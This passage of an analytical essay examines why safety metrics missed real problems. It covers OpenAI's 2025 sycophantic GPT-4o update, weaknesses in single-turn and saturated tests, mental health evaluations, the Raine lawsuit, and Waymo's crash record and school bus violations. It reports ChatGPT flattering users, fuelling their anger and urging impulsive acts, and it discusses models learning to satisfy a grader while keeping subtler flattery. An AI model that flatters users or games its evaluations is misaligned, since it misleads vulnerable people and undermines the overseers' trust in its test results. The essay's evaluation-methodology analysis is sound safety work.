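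The checks that could firmly stop a launch mostly tested whether the model would refuse malicious users who asked for something forbidden. Flattery harms users who ask for nothing forbidden. For example, someone who asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business may be delighted to get enthusiastic praise for the idea.

### How the update came to flatter people

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the replies are scored using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. How the trained model behaves depends on how much weight each signal has.

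Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. In this example, with invented scores, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts a quarter as much as the main signal, the candid reply scores higher overall, at 0.925 to 0.825. If approval counts three-quarters as much, the flattering reply scores higher, at 1.275 to 1.175. The model then learns to flatter, even though nobody rewarded flattery as such.

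OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. In its early assessment, the company thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users rather than tell them the truth or serve their interests.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but several changes that each make a model slightly more agreeable can together make it much more so. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

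### Good scores and a doubtful feeling

The offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", partly in its tone and style. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy in particular.

No launch test measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

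OpenAI followed its measurements rather than its testers' impressions. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

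OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". The decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight, because a company that cancelled an update whenever an expert had a vague misgiving would cancel many good ones. To know how much weight to give the testers, OpenAI needed a record of how often their misgivings had proved right, but it had made only five major updates of this kind since GPT-4o's launch. Rather than simply trusting or ignoring them, it could have asked what felt off, written a few hundred prompts to bring it out, and compared the old and new models' replies.

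OpenAI recognized that such behaviour raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health, but reported no specific injury from those few days. The episode therefore does not count as a disaster, but it is a clear example of a developer's own measurements looking good just before a failure that the developer considered serious enough to reverse.

### User approval as both reward and test

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this failure because it relied on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had partly trained the model on, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would also get high ratings in the test, whether or not its replies were good for users.

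This is close to Goodhart's law, except that approval was already a weak measure of whether advice was sound before it became a training target. Training on it made the weakness matter more, because the model could then learn to give pleasing answers wherever people prefer them to correct ones.

User approval is still worth measuring. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People can judge some replies well, such as code that either runs or doesn't. They are worse at judging replies that confirm what they already hoped or feared. To check those replies, developers need evidence that flattery can't sway so easily, such as an expert's opinion of the advice or the user's own opinion a month later.

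After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and undesirable personality traits as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when they were hard to quantify and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model that August, contained the first published results. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

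The improvement is large, and the results from fixed prompts and real conversations agree. But OpenAI again used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grading method produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. The published comparison also left out the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. A score for that version would have shown most directly whether the new test could have caught the problem.

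### Single messages and long conversations

OpenAI's older test of forbidden content included requests for hateful text and advice on committing crimes. In the simplest form of such a test, a developer sends the model one message, grades the reply and moves on to the next. This takes few resources to run, is easy to repeat and lets developers compare models directly.

Even a perfect score on such a test may be weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone who uses it heavily. Suppose that a model answers 300 single messages about self-harm without one unsafe reply. By the zero-failure bound, its failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a person who received 100 replies on the subject would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply, assuming each reply's risk was independent of the others. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%.

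However, a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A person may confide in it for weeks before asking a question, or give an innocent reason for asking. If the model has already gone along with something it should have declined, its next reply continues from there. A test that starts a new conversation for every message leaves all of this out.

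OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) confirms that the company's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions their intent, a reply that would pass a single-message test, but after many messages it gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

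By August 2025 the older test had another weakness. OpenAI reported that its recent models performed almost perfectly on it, so it had become "relatively saturated" and could no longer be used to detect small changes in safety. Suppose a test has 500 items, and one model fails on 1 in 1,000 items while another fails on 1 in 10,000. The first has a 61% chance of a perfect score and the second a 95% chance, so both will usually score 100% even though the first fails ten times as often. A saturated test can still reveal that a model has become much worse, but it cannot show which of two good models is safer.

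OpenAI therefore built a second set, called Production Benchmarks, of multi-turn conversations modelled on real use and chosen to be difficult. Another language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that do not violate OpenAI's policies.

### The Raine family's lawsuit

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their son Adam had died on April 11. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes their allegation that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it through flattery, and later encouraged his suicide and gave him instructions. Adam died two weeks before the April update, so the family's claim concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o.

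Part of the family's case is that OpenAI designed GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, which created an "illusion of perfect safety scores". Their main evidence comes from the GPT-5 system card. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the family claims that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in conversations with many turns, which would mean it gave an unsafe reply to about one item in four in the longer conversations.

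The two sets differ in more than length, so comparing them does not show how much harm long conversations do. OpenAI designed the newer set to be harder and expected lower scores on it. To isolate the effect of length, OpenAI would have to give the same model the same requests twice, once on their own and once at the end of a long conversation.

The figures also come from a later version of GPT-4o than the one Adam used. OpenAI tested the latest versions of its older models for the GPT-5 card, so the GPT-4o it tested dates from the summer of 2025, several updates after the original launch and some months after his death. The version he used could have scored higher or lower.

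The family's point about construct validity holds despite both objections. A test made up of single messages measures only how a model answers single messages, whatever the score. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is better evidence for the family's point than the gap between 100% and 73.5%.

By the family's account, which Hendrix quotes, OpenAI's automatic filter flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the filter rated the last image he uploaded at 0% risk. If these figures are right, the weekly count was a much better warning than the score of any single message. A filter that rates each message separately can miss a danger that is obvious from the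 sequence.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company replied in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

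The earlier risk factors are directly relevant to whether ChatGPT caused the death, which is a difficult question in any suicide. The count of 100 referrals is weaker evidence about the chatbot's safety. It shows that ChatGPT often responded as OpenAI intended, but the family's complaint is about other replies, and OpenAI's own example of a failure in a long conversation begins with a correct referral. A court could also find that ChatGPT did not cause the death without finding that the launch tests were adequate. Because the cause is disputed, this is so far only an alleged case of severe harm following a good result on a safety metric.

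In January 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to handle *Raine v. OpenAI* together with other suits against the company (Superior Court of California, 2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 suits, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 and says the judge paused them until a trial judge took over.

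By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years. On October 16 Tech Justice Law, a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The Raine family's claims had still not gone to trial in late 2026.

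### Scoring an old model on a new test

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It also created two test sets, a mental health set covering signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and a set covering unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Neither existed when OpenAI released the previous default model on August 15, so the company ran them on that model afterwards.

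In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August model scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, while the October model scored 0.926 and 0.976. The August model had been ChatGPT's default for seven weeks, and it later failed nearly three-quarters of the mental health test, which covered users with signs of serious mental illness.

That does not mean it failed three-quarters of such users, because OpenAI built the test sets around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. These cases are harder than ordinary conversations, and OpenAI warned that the error rates do not represent average use.

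It can also make a successor look better. Suppose an old and a new model each fail 10% of 10,000 difficult conversations, and their failures are unrelated. A developer turns the 1,000 conversations the old model failed into a test. If the old model gives the same replies again, it scores zero. The new model fails only 10% of this set and scores 90%. The two models are equally safe, and a test built from the new model's failures would have reversed the result.

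In practice the effect is smaller, because two models from the same company tend to fail on similar conversations. The August model also scored well above zero, so the set cannot have consisted only of its repeated failures. But OpenAI also used the test's written definitions of good and bad replies to train the October model and track its progress. This is a sensible way to fix a known fault, though it means the test favours the October model.

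OpenAI published other measurements that give an idea of the size of this advantage. They come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The first column below is a calculation from the test scores, and all the figures are reductions in replies that fell short of what OpenAI wanted:

| Subject | Test sets, compared with the August model | Real traffic, compared with the August model | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
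|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 95% | 80% | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |

For self-harm, which OpenAI had been testing for years, the test set and real traffic show similar improvements. For the two subjects with new test sets, the tests show a larger improvement than real traffic does. This would be expected if the way OpenAI built the new sets favoured the October model, but three rows are too few to prove it. The real-traffic figure for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

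The clinicians saw the smallest improvement, even though they compared the October model with the older GPT-4o. Their ratings depend less on OpenAI's automatic grader, but the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so what counts as a failure depends partly on who is judging.

Still, selection cannot explain all of the October model's gain. OpenAI's next reasoning model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, came out in November, after the test sets already existed, but scored 0.684 on mental health, far below the October chat model. Being newer than the test was therefore not enough to get a high score.

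An outside test adds to the doubts about whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer inadequate replies in mental health emergencies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. The group judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's, the journalist Tom Quinn reports. If the two models were equally safe, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 15% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse. But it is also hard to reconcile with a large improvement, at least on the kind of prompt the group used.

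### Unstable scores and slight regressions

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported scores for the same August model again. Its mental health score fell slightly, from 0.273 to 0.251, but its emotional reliance score rose from 0.507 to 0.688 in two weeks, even though OpenAI had already replaced the model. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, and a change in the items or the grader could explain the rise. Anyone comparing scores across the two reports could mistake it for an improvement in safety.

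Comparisons within one report are safer. In the same report, the new chat model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored lower than the October model it replaced, with 0.883 instead of 0.944 on mental health and 0.945 instead of 0.986 on emotional reliance. OpenAI called these regressions slight. But the failure rate roughly doubled on the mental health set, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and rose from 1.4% to 5.5% on the emotional reliance set. Both descriptions are accurate, but the failure rates are more useful to someone worried about failures.

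OpenAI released the model anyway. In early tests on real users, its mental health replies looked slightly better than before and its replies on emotional reliance slightly worse, though confidence in both results was low. The release may have been a reasonable decision, since the test sets were extreme and the model had improved in other ways, including at resisting attempts to trick it. But OpenAI's report did not include a minimum score for release, so a reader could not tell what result would have stopped the launch. The company had added these subjects to its standard safety tests only weeks earlier.

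### Why real traffic does not settle the matter

Counting failures in real conversations instead of artificial tests is difficult because the relevant conversations are a tiny share of the total. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and these signs appear in 0.01% of all messages.

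OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the October estimate still held, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent every week.

An A/B test includes far fewer people. Suppose OpenAI gives a new model to 100,000 people for a week, and about 150 of them have a conversation of this kind. If the old model would have given three of them a dangerous reply and the new one gives six, the number has doubled, but a difference of three people could easily be luck. OpenAI acknowledges that its online measurements of these subjects have wide error bars before launch, and it continues to measure afterwards, when many more people are using the model.

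Finding the conversations is also difficult. In a million messages, about 100 would show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 99 of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 ordinary messages would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so over 90% of the messages it flagged would be harmless. A small change in the detector could therefore greatly change the estimated number of emergencies, as OpenAI warns.

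Artificial tests avoid this problem by collecting hundreds of difficult conversations. They can detect a change that an A/B test would miss, but they cannot show how often it will matter in use. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test, and has to decide in advance what to do if the results conflict.

### Simulated conversations

OpenAI's long test conversations were also limited because they were fixed texts, often containing bad replies from earlier models, and the new model wrote only the final reply. They tested whether a model could recover from a conversation that had already gone wrong, but not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong. The user's messages were responses to the older model, and a real person might have answered the new one differently.

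For GPT-5.3 Instant, which it released in March 2026, OpenAI began to simulate whole conversations. A simulated user, designed to be realistic but difficult, reacts to each reply, so the conversation can take a different course with each model. OpenAI then grades every reply instead of only the last. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) imply that these shares of replies violated the company's policies:

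| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 15.5% | 5.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 8.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 8.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

This is much closer to the way people use ChatGPT, but the results measure the share of replies that broke the rules, not the share of conversations. In the self-harm simulations, 8.9% of GPT-5.3 Instant's replies broke the rules. If each conversation had 20 replies, the bad ones could all fall within about 9% of conversations, or they could be spread so evenly that every conversation contained at least one. For a person in danger, one bad reply may matter more than 19 good ones, so the share of conversations without any violation would be a useful second metric.

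OpenAI had introduced the simulations partly because models were scoring near the maximum on earlier tests. In the first published results, one of the three models already had a perfect score for mental health. That may reflect real progress, but the test could not have measured any further improvement in that model.

The use of simulated users is another reason to doubt the test results. Littlewood and Strigini warned that confidence in a software test result depends on confidence in the simulator. Their concern is stronger here because a person in distress is harder to imitate than the inputs to a machine. For example, if the simulated users are more direct than real ones, a model could do well by recognizing statements that people in danger seldom make.

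GPT-5.3 Instant also did worse than its predecessor on the fixed self-harm test, scoring 0.895, down from 0.923. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It released the model and said it would investigate why the results disagreed. As in April 2025, results from one kind of test were worrying while results from users were reassuring. But this time OpenAI measured the harm itself instead of users' approval, and it published the warning. The simulated score fell by less than one percentage point, and OpenAI did not report how much of either drop could be due to chance.

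Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, which did better than earlier models in all the simulated mental health tests. For this launch, the company also tried a test that did not select for difficult cases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took conversations broadly representative of recent use, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and graded the results automatically. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies one violation in about 2,100 replies before any other safeguards are applied.

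This method estimates how often failures occur in average use, which a set of old failures cannot do. But the new model still continues a conversation that an older model had, so the method cannot reveal a problem that the new model would create gradually. OpenAI used it mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour, and it is well suited to that.

### Danger spread over several conversations

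Even a test that simulates a whole conversation may miss signs of danger, because someone might reveal their distress in one chat and ask an apparently harmless question in another the next day. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the updates improved safe responses by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across several conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

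OpenAI did not publish the scores before and after, but the percentages limit how high the earlier scores could have been, because no model can respond safely more than 100% of the time. The earlier share of safe responses was at most two-thirds if a 50% improvement means that the share grew to one and a half times its size, or at most half if it means a rise of 50 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the 39% improvement implies that GPT-5.5 Instant, without the updates, responded as intended in at most 72% of the scenarios that spanned several conversations.

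These scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the figures do not describe ordinary use, but they show how much a result depends on whether a test counts replies or whole scenarios. In March, OpenAI's chat model complied with the rules in 91% of its replies in simulated conversations about self-harm. Two months later, the company's own figures implied that ChatGPT had been failing in at least a third of the long self-harm scenarios in a different test.

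## 2025 and 2026: Waymo's crash record and its school bus violations

A safety metric a developer chooses for itself can still be informative, and Waymo's crash record is good evidence of this. Cruise's single injury collision in a million miles was too little data to support a conclusion. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had been in about 180 crashes that injured someone. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 841 more such crashes over the same distance, which makes its total 82% lower than theirs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, found a similar reduction in earlier data.

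Yet Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, and in November 2026 California banned the cars from its freeways. Waymo's crash rate had not indicated either problem.

### How Waymo builds its human baseline

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses crashes that police recorded in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then makes two adjustments that tend to raise the human rate.

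The human baseline needs two adjustments. The first is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the recorded number has to be divided by 0.68. The second is for location, because busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones and Waymo's cars spend much of their time there. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo's researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites a driverless service in San Francisco whose human baseline was over 30% above the county's average after the service expanded into denser areas.

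Both adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the size of Waymo's advantage. Without the one for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for unreported crashes when comparing crashes in which an airbag deployed, and it had 82% fewer of those too, so unreported crashes can't explain most of its advantage.

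Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In rear-end crashes, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Careful driving makes a car less likely to hit other vehicles, but does less to prevent them from hitting it.

### The IIHS study

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than estimating how many human crashes were missing.

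They started with reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these, for example because the car was on private property or a person was driving it. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, had the car not carried expensive sensors and a famous name. Where the answer was "maybe", they counted the crash. This left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver:

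| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

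The Austin exception rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the cars were worse there. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human baseline.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but only a large error in that judgment would reverse the overall result. The study excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor, leaving 64. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203, so 139 of the 308 exclusions would have to be wrong to erase the difference. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes excluded as too minor had some sign of police involvement. If that share of Waymo's 308 had been wrongly excluded, its rate would still have been 44% below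 the human rate.

For crashes with an injury or death, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two human baselines differ a great deal in San Francisco. The figures below are crashes with an injury or death per million miles, and the middle column is a calculation from Waymo's published rates:

| Area | Waymo's human baseline | The same without the adjustment for unreported crashes | IIHS's human rate |
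|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the last two columns are nearly equal. For San Francisco, IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, though it depends more on a statistical model. Using IIHS's San Francisco rate, adjusted for unreported crashes in the same way, would still leave Waymo with a large reduction there, about 64% instead of 90%.

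The study confirms that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than people did, but not the exact figure of 82%. It covers less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's current total, all from before 2025, and relies on Waymo for the mileage and the crash reports. In 31 of the 64 crashes the car was empty, so there were fewer people to injure. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot do a similar study of their cars.

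### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. Scanlon and colleagues put the national rate in 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher, and Waymo has only recently driven that far.

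The national rate is a poor comparison, however, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. The IIHS data cover driving more like Waymo's. Away from freeways, human drivers in the four areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

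Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, although the company leaves out any for which it has not obtained a police report. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, its number is between 85% and 99% lower. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker. Even if all three crashes were fatal, that would be half as many fatal crashes as human drivers would have had, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The record therefore suggests that Waymo causes fewer deaths than human drivers but does not prove it.

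### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), the change led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they were blocking it and drive on.

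The first known case was on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of media reports, according to its *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17.

By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The district, quoted in Government Technology, described one car that drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

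Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and reported that no collisions had occurred. The violations are therefore a serious warning, but not an example of severe harm following a good safety metric.

The violations continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin on January 12, 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody crashed. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published this account in March. The car moved off after a person gave a wrong answer, whereas in the cases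 behind the recall the software itself had made the cars drive on.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In its opening summary, NHTSA states that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the remedy.

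The correction may have made violations less frequent without ending them, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished correcting it, and roughly nine months of school followed before the query. If the cars had passed buses at a constant rate, about four-fifths of the incidents would have come after the correction. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

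### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On November 11, the California DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

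Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also paused freeway trips elsewhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo had already recalled its software that year over freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides in the state in 2026. Neither Waymo's comparison with human drivers nor the IIHS study includes freeways, so the 82% reduction on city streets is not evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are on freeways.

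### Why the crash rate did not change

If a car passes a stopped school bus and no child is in its path, the crash count doesn't change, however often this happens. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *PE26001 Open Resume* (2026) records that Waymo reported minor injuries. The injury count includes that crash but not the incident in Austin in which a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

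Even injuries would have been hard to see in the total. Ten more injury crashes by June 2026, all involving children getting off school buses, would have lowered Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82.1% to 81.1%. The total also covers all driving since the service began, so it combines the two months of the bus fault with years of driving by other software versions.

The other difficulty is that every car runs nearly the same software. Suppose 1% of human drivers habitually ignore stopped school buses. Among 3,000 drivers there will be about 30 offenders, and the number will hardly change from year to year. Now suppose each new software version has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes cars ignore stopped buses. A fleet of 3,000 cars will usually have no offenders, but occasionally it will have 3,000. The long-run average is 30 in both cases. Waymo's recall resembles the second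 case, since the filing listed the defect as present in 100% of the affected vehicles.

This undermines the zero-failure bound, which requires independent trials. For faults that arrive with a new version, the number of trials is closer to the number of versions than to the number of miles. If 20 versions in a row had no such fault, the chance of one in the next version could still be as high as 14%, even if each had driven millions of miles. The real chance may be far lower, because engineers test each version before release and successive versions have much in common, but the mileage alone cannot establish that.

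Shared software has an advantage too. Waymo corrected its whole fleet in 12 days, and no city could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast.

### Judging by overall injuries

People who judge Waymo by its total record can point to the 841 injury crashes that, by Waymo's figures, its cars avoided, including 55 with serious injuries or deaths. Restrictions that send passengers back to human drivers would lose some of that benefit. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. If regulators had grounded the whole fleet for a month over the school bus violations, and human drivers had covered the same miles, there would have been about 50 more injury crashes, about three of them serious. The real number would be lower because Waymo drives some of its miles without passengers. Still, the illegal passes would have to be very dangerous to justify grounding the fleet.

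It also seems inconsistent to hold a driverless car to a rule that people around it are breaking. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. The Austin incident, in which five drivers passed the bus, supports his point, although one street on one morning does not show how often people do this in general.

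### Separate limits for particular hazards

An average can improve while one group becomes worse off. A fleet could injure more children at bus stops, for example, and still reduce total injuries by preventing hundreds among adults at intersections. Those children did not choose the service and may get nothing from it. They also rely on cars obeying the rule, since a child who sees the stop arm come out has reason to think that crossing is safe. Unlike an injury rate, a limit on illegal passes can take effect before anyone is hurt. When every car shares a fault, waiting for injuries to reveal it could allow many more.

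The argument from total injuries is strongest against grounding the whole fleet, but regulators can limit one hazard without doing that. California restricted only freeway driving. Austin's schools asked for a pause at pick-up and drop-off times, and the city accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles. Such restrictions preserve most of the reduction in injuries, so even a good overall record is no reason to oppose them. They would be harder to justify if there were so many that driverless cars could barely operate, or if human drivers took over the trips and were worse at the same task.

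Separate counts can also ease concerns about a system. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026, Waymo had had nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected under its baseline.

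For school buses, the useful metric would be illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that a software version fails less than once in 1,000. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, and the bus in the January case had cameras that filmed human drivers breaking the same law, so the rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers could be measured without waiting for a child to be hit.

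## 2023 to 2026: Who should choose the metrics for releasing an AI system

Outsiders can dispute Waymo's safety record because the company has to report its crashes to a federal agency. Developers of language models, by contrast, have mostly chosen for themselves which tests a new model must pass, what score counts as a pass and how much of the result to publish.

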